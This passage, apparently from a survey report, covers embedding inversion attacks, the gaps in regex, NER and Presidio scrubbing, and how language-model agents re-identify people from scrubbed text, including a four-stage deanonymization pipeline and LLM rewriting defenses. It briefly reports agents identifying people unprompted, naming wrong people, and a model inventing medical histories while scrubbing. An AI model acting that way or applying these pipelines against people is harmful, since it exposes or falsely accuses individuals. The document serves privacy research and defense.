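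A more basic limitation is that the training vectors from both encoders came from the same collection, although the texts were different. Even for the medical test, the researchers had trained the translator on the "unknown" encoder's vectors for Wikipedia text. Someone who steals a hospital's database gets only medical vectors. They would have to train on those and whatever medical text they could find for their own encoder. A mismatch between the two might make the translation worse, but training on medical text might improve the results for medical records. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

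Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, criticises vec2vec as expensive and unstable, and replaces its neural networks with a much simpler procedure:

1. Sort each collection of vectors into 20 clusters, and compute how similar the centres of the clusters are to each other.
2. Pair up the clusters from the two collections so that the two sets of similarities agree as closely as possible. If three clusters form a tight group in one collection, they should correspond to a tight group in the other.
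3. Describe every vector by its similarity to each cluster centre. Vectors from the two collections with similar descriptions probably have similar meanings, so they can serve as approximate pairs.
4. Find the rotation that best maps one collection onto the other using these pairs, then repeatedly look for better pairs and adjust the rotation.

Clustering depends partly on chance, so Dar repeats the first two steps 30 times and combines the results. The whole procedure takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. With about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, it found 96% to 100% of the correct matches for the same 20 combinations of encoders. For GTR to E5, it found 98%, compared with 84% for vec2vec. One pair of encoders needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and even with occasional failures, about 90% of that pair's matches were correct.

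This is good independent support for the main idea, that someone can align two sets of embeddings without any pairs. Dar compared the new results with vec2vec's published ones and did not rerun vec2vec, so this isn't a replication. Dar used only the Wikipedia-based collection and did not try to recover text or attributes, so the drop on medical records remains unexplained. Both collections again came from the same source, which matters even more here because step 2 relies on both having roughly the same clusters.

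### Evidence from real breaches

None of these studies reports that anyone has inverted embeddings stolen in a real breach. Huang and colleagues describe hypothetical leaks from a health chatbot and a job recommendation site. The experiments use public or research collections, such as the Enron emails and MIMIC-III.

This is only weak evidence that inversion hasn't happened, because victims can't see it happening and the results could look like an ordinary leak of text. Thieves often don't need inversion, which is a better reason to think it is rare. The exposed Chroma databases, for example, held the text as well as the embeddings.

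Lack of tools is unlikely to hold attackers back for long. The researchers' own code for TEIA, ALGEN, vec2vec and mini-vec2vec is public, and Xiao has put a demonstration of another inversion attack online.

### Requirements and results

The scores below come from different texts and encoders, so they give only a rough idea of how the attacks compare.

| Attack | Access to the encoder | What must leak | What it recovered |
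|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | About 5 million training pairs, then up to 3,200 queries per text | The target vector | 92% of 32-token passages word for word, at best |
| ZSinvert | Up to 900 queries per token | The target vector | Token F1 of roughly 50 to 60 |
| Zero2Text | Queries during the attack | The target vector | Approximate sentences |
| TEIA | None | The target vector and 4,000 to 8,000 pairs | ROUGE-L of 10 to 22, but most ages and diseases in formulaic medical sentences |
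| ALGEN | None | The target vector and up to 1,000 pairs | ROUGE-L of 38 to 46, with few correct names or dates |
| vec2vec | None | About 50,000 vectors or more | Some topics and diseases, and fragments of emails |
| mini-vec2vec | None | About 26,000 vectors | 96% to 100% of matches between encoders (no attempt to recover text) |

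## What regular expressions and name detection miss

Scrubbing a text before embedding it would limit all of these attacks, but only for the details that the scrubbing software finds.

### How the software finds identifiers

A regular expression for email addresses might match letters, digits and dots, then an @ sign, then a domain such as example.org. Programmers can add conditions to a pattern. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used one that removes a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth". This keeps the years of employment in a résumé, but it would also miss a birth date written as "born on 17 April".

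Many official numbers end in a checksum, a digit calculated from the others. To check the British health service number 943 476 5919, scrubbing software multiplies the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, then adds the results to get 299. Dividing by 11 leaves a remainder of 2, and 11 − 2 = 9, which matches the last digit. Only about one in 11 random ten-digit numbers passes, so the software can ignore most ten-digit order numbers. But if a receptionist mistypes one digit of a real health service number, it fails the test, and software that requires a valid checksum leaves it in the text with nine digits correct.

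**Word lists.** The software can also look up each word in lists of first names, surnames and towns. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) describes rules and lists as precise on well-formed identifiers but prone to fail when people misspell words or write in fragments.

A named-entity recognition (NER) model uses the words around a name as well as the name itself, so it can label "Keller" as a person in "Keller wrote that" even if no list includes the name. Yashwant and colleagues compared scrubbing with and without NER on 100 invented résumés. Patterns, plus a rule that removes the applicant's known name, caught every phone number and address but missed all 100 referee names. When they added an NER model, it caught them all. This was an easy test, with one résumé layout and only five different referee names.

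Presidio, Microsoft's free tool, combines these methods. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, it runs many small detectors, called recognisers, over the same text. Each recogniser returns a category, a position and a score. Nearby words can raise the score, so a row of digits scores higher after the word "passport". Presidio drops hits that score below a threshold and replaces the rest with placeholders. *Hardening x402* (2026) reports that pattern recognisers return 0.85 or 1.0 depending on the checksum, and that these scores are rules of thumb, not probabilities. Setting the threshold at 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the hits will be right.

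### One sentence through each layer

Suppose a clinic wants to share this invented sentence: "Anna Keller, 47, the only heart specialist for children in Norbridge, wrote from anna.keller@example.org that she has taken sertraline since her car accident on 3 March 2024."

| Layer | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Patterns | The email address and the date |
| Checksums | Nothing, because the sentence contains no official number |
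| Word lists | "Anna", and "Keller" and "Norbridge" if the lists include them |
| NER | "Anna Keller" as a person, "Norbridge" as a place, and the date |

If every layer works perfectly, the scrubbed text reads, "PERSON, 47, the only heart specialist for children in LOCATION, wrote from EMAIL that she has taken sertraline since her car accident on DATE."

Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists categories for dates, places, nationality, religion, politics and dozens of official numbers, but none for age, job or medication. A newer release of Presidio has a recogniser for clinical terms, which might remove "sertraline". Some NER models label ages as dates, so "47" might also be removed by luck, but the job would almost certainly stay.

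### How few people the remaining details fit

The estimate below uses assumed figures for an imaginary country of 60 million people. Each row adds one detail to those above it.

| Remaining detail | Assumption | Other people expected to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Heart specialist for children | The country has 500 | 499 |
| "She" | Half are women | 250 |
| 47 | Ages are spread evenly from 35 to 64 | 8.3 |
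| The only one in town | One in ten is the only one in a town | 0.83 |
| Takes sertraline | One in ten takes it | 0.083 |

If we expect m other people to fit, the chance that nobody else does is roughly e⁻ᵐ. This chance is about 44% if we leave out the medication and 92% if we include it. Multiplying the shares is accurate only if the details are unrelated, which is probably not quite true, since specialists who work alone may be older than average. But even if the estimate of 0.83 other people is five times too low, we would expect only about four others to fit.

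The job narrows the search the most, because it reduces 60 million people to 500. If the sentence described a nurse instead, and the country had 500,000 nurses, 90% of them women, with ages spread evenly from 25 to 64, more than 11,000 women would match on job, sex and age.

A stranger could find heart specialists in a public directory, and *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) showed that a language model with web search can now do this kind of research automatically. Few outsiders know who takes sertraline, so in practice the prescription is less likely to help them identify the patient than to be the private fact they learn by doing so. The accident may be a better clue. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to Washington State hospital records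 that contained no names or addresses.

Some organisations also keep place names on purpose. Yashwant and colleagues kept the applicant's city and employer because both are useful and the city alone doesn't identify anyone. But the example describes exactly one person when "Norbridge" is left in.

### K-anonymity and Sweeney's estimate

Researchers first studied this problem in tables. A table is k-anonymous if every row shares its combination of quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 other rows. Suppose a table lists three women aged 44, 47 and 49, with postcodes 80331, 80333 and 80336. Every row is unique, so k = 1. Changing the ages to "40–49" and the postcodes to "8033*" makes the three rows look the same, so k = 3. According to *RAT-Bench*, the British standard for anonymous health data is k = 5.

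A high k doesn't protect everything. If all three women have diabetes, anyone who knows that a particular woman is in the table learns her diagnosis without finding her row.

In 2000, Sweeney estimated that three ordinary details, postcode, date of birth and sex, together single out 87% of Americans. In 2006, Philippe Golle lowered the estimate to 63%, which is still most of the population. A rough calculation gives similar figures. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. In a postcode with 10,000 residents, the chance that nobody else shares a given resident's birth date and sex is about e^(−10,000/58,400), or 84%. With 30,000 residents, it is about 60%.

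The owner of a table can check every column, but a letter has no columns, so anyone computing k for it must first decide which of its details an outsider might know.

### Detection errors, scope errors and recall

Software that covers names but misses "Ana Keler" because of the spelling has made a detection error, and a better detector could catch the name. Leaving in "the only heart specialist for children" because no category covers jobs is an error of scope, which would remain even with a perfect detector for the existing categories. Microsoft defines an entity in Presidio as text that can directly identify someone, which excludes most quasi-identifiers by design.

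Developers measure detectors by recall, the share of identifiers found, and precision, the share of hits that are identifiers. Suppose an annotator marks six identifiers in the example: the name, age, job, town, email address and date of the accident. The scrubber removed four, so its recall is 4/6, or 67%. Its precision is 100%, but would have been 4/5, or 80%, if it had also masked "sertraline" as a name. If the annotator marks only the four identifiers in categories the scrubber covers, recall is 100%, and the test can't show that the scrubber covers too few categories.

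Even a detector with 99% recall leaves many documents exposed. If a document contains n identifiers and the detector misses each one independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

*Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* reports 28,867 identifiers in the 1,304 hospital records released for the 2014 i2b2 competition, or about 22 per record. The children's cancer notes that Palacios and colleagues studied have about 53 identifiers each.

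| Type of document | Identifiers per document | Documents with at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Short support ticket (assumed) | 3 | 3% |
| i2b2 hospital record | 22 | 20% |
| Children's cancer note | 53 | 41% |

For a company with a million tickets, 3% is about 30,000. Real misses tend to cluster, because a detector that fails to recognize an unusual name may miss it every time. As a result, fewer documents are exposed, but each contains more missed identifiers. Many misses are also harmless, since only 8% of the i2b2 identifiers are patients' names and 43% are dates.

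### What the older benchmarks found

By 2020, the best models reached an F1 above 98 out of 100 on the i2b2 records. (F1 combines precision and recall, as in the scores for inversion.) But a model can score this high and still miss a whole category of identifiers. The i2b2 annotators included some quasi-identifiers, such as professions and hospitals, but only 413 of the 28,867 identifiers are professions. A detector that missed every profession and nothing else would still have a recall of 98.6%.

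Pilán, Lison and colleagues designed the Text Anonymization Benchmark to avoid this. Twelve law students read 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and marked whatever could help identify one particular person in each. Of the 155,006 mentions they examined, they classed 4.4% as direct identifiers and 63.4% as quasi-identifiers, and decided the rest did not need masking.

The benchmark counts an identifier as protected only if the software masks every mention of it. This is a strict rule but a sensible one, since a reader needs to see a name only once. A detector that finds each mention with 95% probability would fully hide a name that occurs four times in only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of cases. The results were:

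| System | Direct identifiers protected | Quasi-identifiers protected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General NER model | 94.0% | 87.4% | 44.1% |
| Presidio, default settings | 46.0% | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| Presidio, also masking organisations | 46.3% | 80.2% | 54.2% |
| Longformer, trained on these court cases | 100% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

Presidio did badly on direct identifiers because it missed every court case number, which anyone can use to look up the case. The general NER model caught these numbers only because it had a category for numbers of any kind, and would have missed them if they had contained letters. Its low precision means that more than half of what it masked did not need masking.

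Longformer, a language model that can process long documents, did best because it was trained on the students' decisions about what to mask. Most of its errors involved organisations, personal characteristics such as jobs, and details that fit no category. The students often disagreed, so no system could have matched all of them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared detectors on 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, which had typos, missing punctuation, slang or a mixture of languages. They tested spaCy, a popular free NER model; Presidio, which uses spaCy to find names and places; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that they asked to list the identifiers. Recall for Presidio and Qwen was:

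| Identifier | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal name | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Place | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Telephone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |

Presidio missed email addresses written as "john at gmail dot com", phone numbers with extensions, and card numbers with odd spacing. Scores for places were low partly because the test used computer-generated town names such as "Salaston". Detectors would probably do better on Boston, though perhaps not on a small village.

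Qwen would protect people better than its scores suggest, because Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a hit only if its label was right. Qwen labelled many card numbers as social security numbers and many towns as part of a street address, but a scrubber that masks every hit would still have removed both. However, the scoring was generous in counting part of a name as the whole name. Qwen also returned unusable output for 14 of the messy examples, so a scrubber relying on it would have removed nothing from those.

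*RAT-Bench* estimates how often a text still identifies someone after scrubbing. It counts people as re-identified if a language model recovers a direct identifier, or enough quasi-identifiers that fewer than five Americans would share them. The risk was 44% when identifiers appeared in their standard form and 69% when they appeared in unusual forms. When a text only implied a detail, most of the 12 scrubbing tools barely reduced the risk. The researchers deliberately selected people with distinctive combinations of details, so these percentages would be too high for an average person.

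Scrubbing tools also miss private text in languages other than English. In *RAT-Bench*, tools built on NER often did poorly on Spanish and Chinese, while language models did well. OpenAI has released privacy-filter, a detection model that covers eight categories. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured its F1 at only 58.7 on the sample test that comes with the model, and non-English addresses were the largest group of misses.

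Scores can be even lower when a test combines many sources. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio had the best F1 of the ready-made detectors, at 13.9. Scores were low partly because general NER models have no category for passwords or account numbers, so they scored zero on both.

Hospital notes give a better idea of how detectors perform on real text. On their 100 children's cancer notes, Palacios and colleagues found:

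| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| spaCy and patterns | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed PII, a medical NER model | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model | 96.0% | 88.3% |

Even the language models often missed local identifiers, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital or the name of a building. When the researchers named such categories in the instructions, Claude found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed. They wrote those instructions after studying Claude's errors on the same notes, so the gain might be smaller on other notes.

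The language models also flagged 414 details that the human annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all to be real identifiers. The researchers then corrected the annotations for the ten notes with the most disagreement, and Claude's recall with the original instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. Those ten notes were the worst cases, but other published recall figures may also be too high because annotators missed identifiers.

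*Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) reached a different ranking using 3,650 records from a British hospital group. Microsoft's commercial Azure service found 95.0% of identifying words with 92.8% precision, while a January 2024 version of GPT-4 found 92.4% with 87.4% precision. Palacios and colleagues used newer language models and did not test Azure, so the two studies don't really conflict.

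Kuo and colleagues also showed that fixing one error can cause another. AnonCAT, a specialised medical tool, at first found only 24% of telephone numbers because it didn't recognise the hospitals' internal extensions. After the researchers adapted it to local records, it found 99% of the numbers, but the share of names it found fell from 98% to 79%.

Fewer studies test quasi-identifiers separately. *Beyond De-Identification* (2025) did so for medical texts and found that several open language models were worse at finding them than BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on annotated examples. Training BERT this way still requires annotators to decide what counts as a quasi-identifier.

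### What Safe Harbor removes

HIPAA's Safe Harbor method avoids that decision for most details by fixing the list in advance. Its 18 categories, which also apply to the patient's relatives, employers and household members, are:

- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
- dates related to the person, except the year, and ages over 89;
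- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses (five categories);
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers (seven categories);
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers;
- full-face photographs and similar images;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

Under this condition, the hospital must not actually know of a remaining risk, including from details that identify someone only when combined with other information. The US health department interprets this narrowly, so reading about re-identification research doesn't give a hospital actual knowledge that its own records are identifiable.

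In Anna Keller's case, Safe Harbor would keep "47" and "2024". "The only heart specialist for children" probably falls under Safe Harbor's last category, like "the only vet" in Maria Lopez's case. A clerk who knows the district would also have actual knowledge that the phrase points to her. A program that masks names and dates in 100,000 notes doesn't cover that category and has no access to what the clerk knows. Palacios and colleagues argue that the last category also covers hospital abbreviations and building names, which few standard detectors look for.

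### The case for simple scrubbing

Supporters of simple scrubbing point out that the alternative is often no scrubbing. The law students took an average of 22 minutes to annotate and check each court case, so 10,000 cases would take almost 3,700 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The fastest design with an NER model in Yashwant and colleagues' test took 13.5 milliseconds per résumé, so it could process 10,000 résumés, which are much shorter than court cases, in under three minutes. If a company is about to send the text to a language model, scrubbing it first adds only 0.15% to a typical nine-second request.

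Simple tools are also easier to audit. A pattern gives the same result every time, and anyone who can read it can see why it matched. Microsoft's Presidio includes a trace of each decision. A language model, however, may change text it was only supposed to scrub. Kuo and colleagues found that Gemma-7b, a small model from Google, invented medical histories, including an injury from one month earlier. A researcher using those records later couldn't know that the injury never happened.

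Removing too much text also does harm. Without dates, a researcher can't tell whether a symptom began before or after a treatment. Llama-3-8B found 99% of the identifying words in Kuo and colleagues' records, but fewer than 8% of the words it removed were identifying, and the rest included diagnoses.

Pattern matching and name detection can also remove too much. In Palacios and colleagues' test, spaCy combined with patterns produced 7,832 false alarms in 100 notes, because spaCy mistook medicines, diagnoses and body parts for names. Operators can suppress such errors with a list of exceptions, but the list can let real names through. Yashwant and colleagues' model labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so they told the software to ignore any supposed name containing that word, a rule that would also let through the name of a referee called Jack.

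Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running patterns, an NER model and a language model side by side, because they miss different things. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) tested such a combination on clinical notes, and the language model did most of the detecting. Adding a list of names from the US census raised recall by about three percentage points when the language model was left out. When the language model was included, the list found only two or three more identifiers and caused many more false alarms.

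## How people are re-identified from scrubbed text

A scrubber that removed every name and number would still leave people's jobs, habits and opinions in the text. Whether those details identify anyone depends on what else a reader can find out and how much effort that takes.

### Search logs and film ratings

In August 2006, AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 users, after replacing their usernames with numbers. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia who had searched for businesses in her town and for people with her surname. The same year, Netflix released film ratings by nearly half a million subscribers, also without names. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a handful of a subscriber's ratings could often find that person's record, for example by comparing the ratings with public reviews on IMDb.

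The reporters had to read through searches by hand, and the Netflix attack needed data in neat tables and an algorithm designed for them. Language models remove much of this work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models that can work in several steps and use tools such as web search, on the Netflix problem. With the sparsest data, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes identified people without being asked.

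### Inferring facts about an author

A text can reveal where its writer lives without naming the place. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented Reddit comment that complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual manoeuvre.

Researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 then inferred the attributes from each person's comments. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three was right 95.2% of the time. The labelling took the researchers about 112 hours, and they estimate that the model was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than people.

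GPT-4's answers counted as right if they agreed with the researchers' labels, because the Reddit users never confirmed anything. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal such facts, and left out labels they were unsure of. The 85.5% is therefore good evidence that a model can replace a human reader, but accuracy would probably be lower for a random Reddit user.

The researchers then ran the comments through a commercial scrubber from Microsoft's Azure service. They set it to mask places, people, organisations, events, dates, ages and other numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. For the five attributes the scrubber was supposed to cover, the effect depended on how hard the researchers had found the inference:

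| Difficulty for a human reader | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Scrubbing worked best on the easiest cases, where the author usually stated the fact outright. It also helped at level 4, where a human reader often had to look something up, such as a local event whose name the scrubber would remove. The last row is probably based on only 13 labels, of which GPT-4 got nine right before scrubbing and eight after, so we can conclude little from it.

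A few facts, such as age, town and job, can be enough to single a person out, but they don't directly reveal a name. Later systems have automated more of the profiling. AutoProfiler, a 2025 system of four language-model agents, extracted attributes with 85% to 92% accuracy, but its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to put names to profiles.

### Matching accounts at scale

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the matching too. Their method has four stages:

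1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarises the details that might identify them, such as their city, profession and hobbies.
2. **Search.** An encoder embeds the summaries, and a similarity search finds the candidates closest to the person in question.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the closest candidates and picks the most likely match.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker scores the proposed matches by confidence and discards the doubtful ones.

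The fourth stage lets an attacker balance recall (the share of people they match correctly) against precision (the share of their guesses that are correct). A stricter threshold raises precision and lowers recall.

To measure either, the researchers needed to know the right answers. Each of their three tests gets them in a different way:

- **Hacker News and LinkedIn.** Some users of Hacker News, a technology forum, link to their LinkedIn page. The researchers removed the link, along with names and other direct identifiers, and tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000.
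- **Film discussions on Reddit.** They took 9,781 people who posted both in a large film forum and in smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate people. The method could use only opinions about films.
- **Reddit before and after.** They split each user's comments into an earlier and a later half with a one-year gap between them, then tried to match 5,000 earlier halves to the right later halves among 10,000.

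For comparison, they adapted the Netflix attack, which counts what two profiles have in common and gives rare items more weight. In the film test, a film that c people had rated got a weight of 1/log(1 + c). A film with 9 ratings therefore counted four times as much as one with 9,999. The results were:

| Test | Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
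| | Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| | All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Film discussions | All four stages | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Before and after | Adapted Netflix attack | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| | Embedding search only | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| | All four stages | 67.3% | 38.4% |

In the first test, 45.1% recall at 99% precision means about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. The film test was much harder, partly because nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users who had mentioned ten or more films in both, so someone who writes more under one pseudonym is much easier to find.

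All three tests probably overstate recall against people who are trying to hide. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page has made no effort to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps apart. The researchers also left in cities, employers and the names of colleagues. A standard scrubber would have masked at least some of these, so the first test measures re-identification after only light scrubbing.

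Lermen and colleagues acknowledge these biases, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary profiles. Precision also depends on how many of the people being sought are in the candidate pool at all, and everyone in the tests above was. If a share π of them are, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here TPR is recall, FMR is the share of people in the pool whom the attacker matches to the wrong candidate, and FPIR is the share of people outside the pool whom the attacker matches to anyone. When π is small, the last term dominates.

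The researchers report that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, the attack still achieves about 9% recall at 90% precision. Their test was too small to support this claim. Suppose an attacker looks for 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are in the pool. At 9% recall, the attack correctly matches 90 people. To reach 90% precision, it can wrongly match only ten of the other 9,999,000, or about one in a million. The researchers tested 5,000 people without a match. An attack that wrongly matched one such person in 10,000 would have a 61% chance of making no mistakes in that test, but it would make about 1,000 among the 10 million, and its precision would be around 8%.

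The size of the pool matters less. In the first test, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55% as the pool grew from 1,000 candidates to 89,000. Matching is therefore most reliable for an attacker who has good reason to think the person is in the pool, such as an employer who suspects one of its staff wrote an anonymous complaint.

### Identifying interviewees through web search

The same researchers also tested an agent that had no list of candidates and had to search the web. They gave it summaries of 338 Hacker News users, without direct identifiers. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per person. On Reddit, it named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly. It did worse with people who had asked for career advice, naming nine of 36 correctly and one wrongly, probably because their posts were less distinctive.

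A more realistic test became possible in December 2025, when the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after redacting some details. The AI interviewer had asked the 125 scientists among the participants to describe a recent project, and a research project can identify a person nearly as well as a name can.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 scientists who seemed to be discussing published work and had an agent look for the publications. The agent was very confident in seven matches. Li checked these by hand and accepted six. The seventh scientist's project was probably still under review, though the agent had found earlier papers apparently by much the same team. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

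Six is 25% of the 24, but only about 5% of all the scientists. Finding a paper doesn't always identify the interviewee, because most papers have several authors, though some of the matches were to theses, which have only one.

Li told Anthropic about the results a day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been warned not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It later clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description, but by 8 January 2026 it had taken no further action. Li points out that the interviewer's script for another group of participants had promised that their answers wouldn't be "personally attributed"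 to them.

Lermen's team tried to identify 33 of the scientists with their own agent. They judged nine of its matches correct and two wrong, and the agent gave no name for the other 22. Wen and Li later tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews. A first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of them pointed to the published dataset itself and three to businesses. The researchers eventually accepted 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. For most of these, the model had to name the same person in at least three of four runs. Repeating the runs removes random errors, but not mistakes the model might make every time. No interviewee has confirmed any of these matches, so the true error rate is unknown.

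### Interviews with known answers

Wen and Li built AgentDoxx to get around this problem. They started with 822 real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users answer questions from the public, and collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to. They then had a language model invent an interview with each person about using AI at work. The researchers removed direct identifiers, including all personal names, and blocked search results from the forum. Thirty people tried to tell some of the invented interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

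Fifteen combinations of model and settings then tried to identify the interviewees. The five best named the right person for 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews, taking between 41 and 258 seconds on average. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards.

These figures count an interview as solved if any of the names in the answer was right. For six of the strongest set-ups, only 18% to 45% of the proposed names were correct. Among the names that the model had marked as high or very high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. An attacker can therefore discard most of the false matches without knowing the right answers, though this worked badly for some other models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 44% of the names marked "high" were correct, compared with 97% of those marked "very high".

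False matches can harm people with no connection to the text. In some cases the model chose somebody else even though the right name appeared in the search results, and 82% of those answers named a specific wrong person.

Cutting off web search would not stop the attack, because three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees from memory alone. Success depended heavily on profession. On average across the set-ups, the attack gave confident, correct answers for 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, perhaps because a professor's publications point to one person while a whole cast shares a film credit.

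The gap between 48% in AgentDoxx and 3.4% in the real interviews probably comes mostly from who was in each group. Everyone in AgentDoxx had a public profile, and its interviews were based on web pages that a search might find. A nurse describing her week may mention nothing that appears online. The 48% is therefore better read as the risk for people with a substantial public record. The 3.4% is a rough figure for one group of professionals that could rise as more of their work is published.

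### Rewriting the text instead of masking it

One defense against re-identification is to have a language model find ordinary details that could identify someone and make them vaguer. It might change "the only heart specialist for children in Norbridge" to "a doctor in a small town".

Wen and Li first compared some simpler changes on 143 of their interviews, all of which at least one model had solved. They averaged the results over 12 set-ups:

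| Change to the interview | People identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks named entities | 62.0% |
| Presidio, followed by a paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Masking passages that a small model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |

After Presidio, at least one of the 12 set-ups still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of cases. The small model in the fourth row was trained on records of earlier attacks to recognize passages that revealed who people were. False details worked about equally well on average, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name. The false details also make the text untrue. Telling the attacking model to respect privacy lowered the average further, to 21.6%, but a data owner can't rely on this because an attacker can leave the instruction out.

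In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) proposed a more systematic method. One language model tries to infer the author's attributes and explains its reasoning. A second rewrites the passages that reveal those attributes, and the two repeat this for several rounds. If an author writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, masking "25" would still let a reader work out their age from the iPhone's release date. The first model would still be able to infer the age, so the second would have to change the iPhone reference too.

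On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original text, 66.3% after the Azure scrubber and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. Rewriting without the first model's feedback was about ten percentage points less effective. The method hid cities much better than countries, which is sensible because a city narrows the search far more. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got 46.1% of the countries right but only 1.3% of the cities, compared with 24.6% of the cities after Azure.

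Fifty people also rated samples of invented conversations. The rewrites averaged 0.89 out of 1 for readability, compared with 0.38 for Azure's masked versions, and 0.73 compared with 0.47 for preserving the meaning. Each round cost less than $0.035 per comment.

The main weakness of this test is that GPT-4 both gave the rewriter feedback and acted as the final attacker, so the rewriter had already adjusted to the model it was tested against. GPT-4 also had no web access.

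Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested rewriting against agents that do. They used 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. Their own method, AURA, works as follows:

1. A model with web search reads the original and lists details that could identify the speaker, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age and occupation.
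2. Language models infer and rewrite in rounds, much as in the earlier method.
3. The software compares the result with the original and masks only the passages that changed.
4. A language model writes several sets of replacements for the masked passages. The software picks a set that reveals little, and considers usefulness only to break ties.

To measure usefulness, the researchers listed 340 facts about who the speakers were and 732 about how they used AI, then paired each speaker fact with each usage fact from the same interview. A pair survives only if another model can recover both facts from the rewritten text. If a rewrite keeps 75% of the speaker facts and 96% of the usage facts, it keeps 0.75 × 0.96 = 72% of the pairs. This measure is demanding but reasonable, because a researcher may want to know how nurses use AI, not just that someone uses it in a certain way.

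| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 of 53 | 33 of 53 | 23 of 53 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 12 of 53 | 18 of 53 | 11 of 53 | 87.0% |
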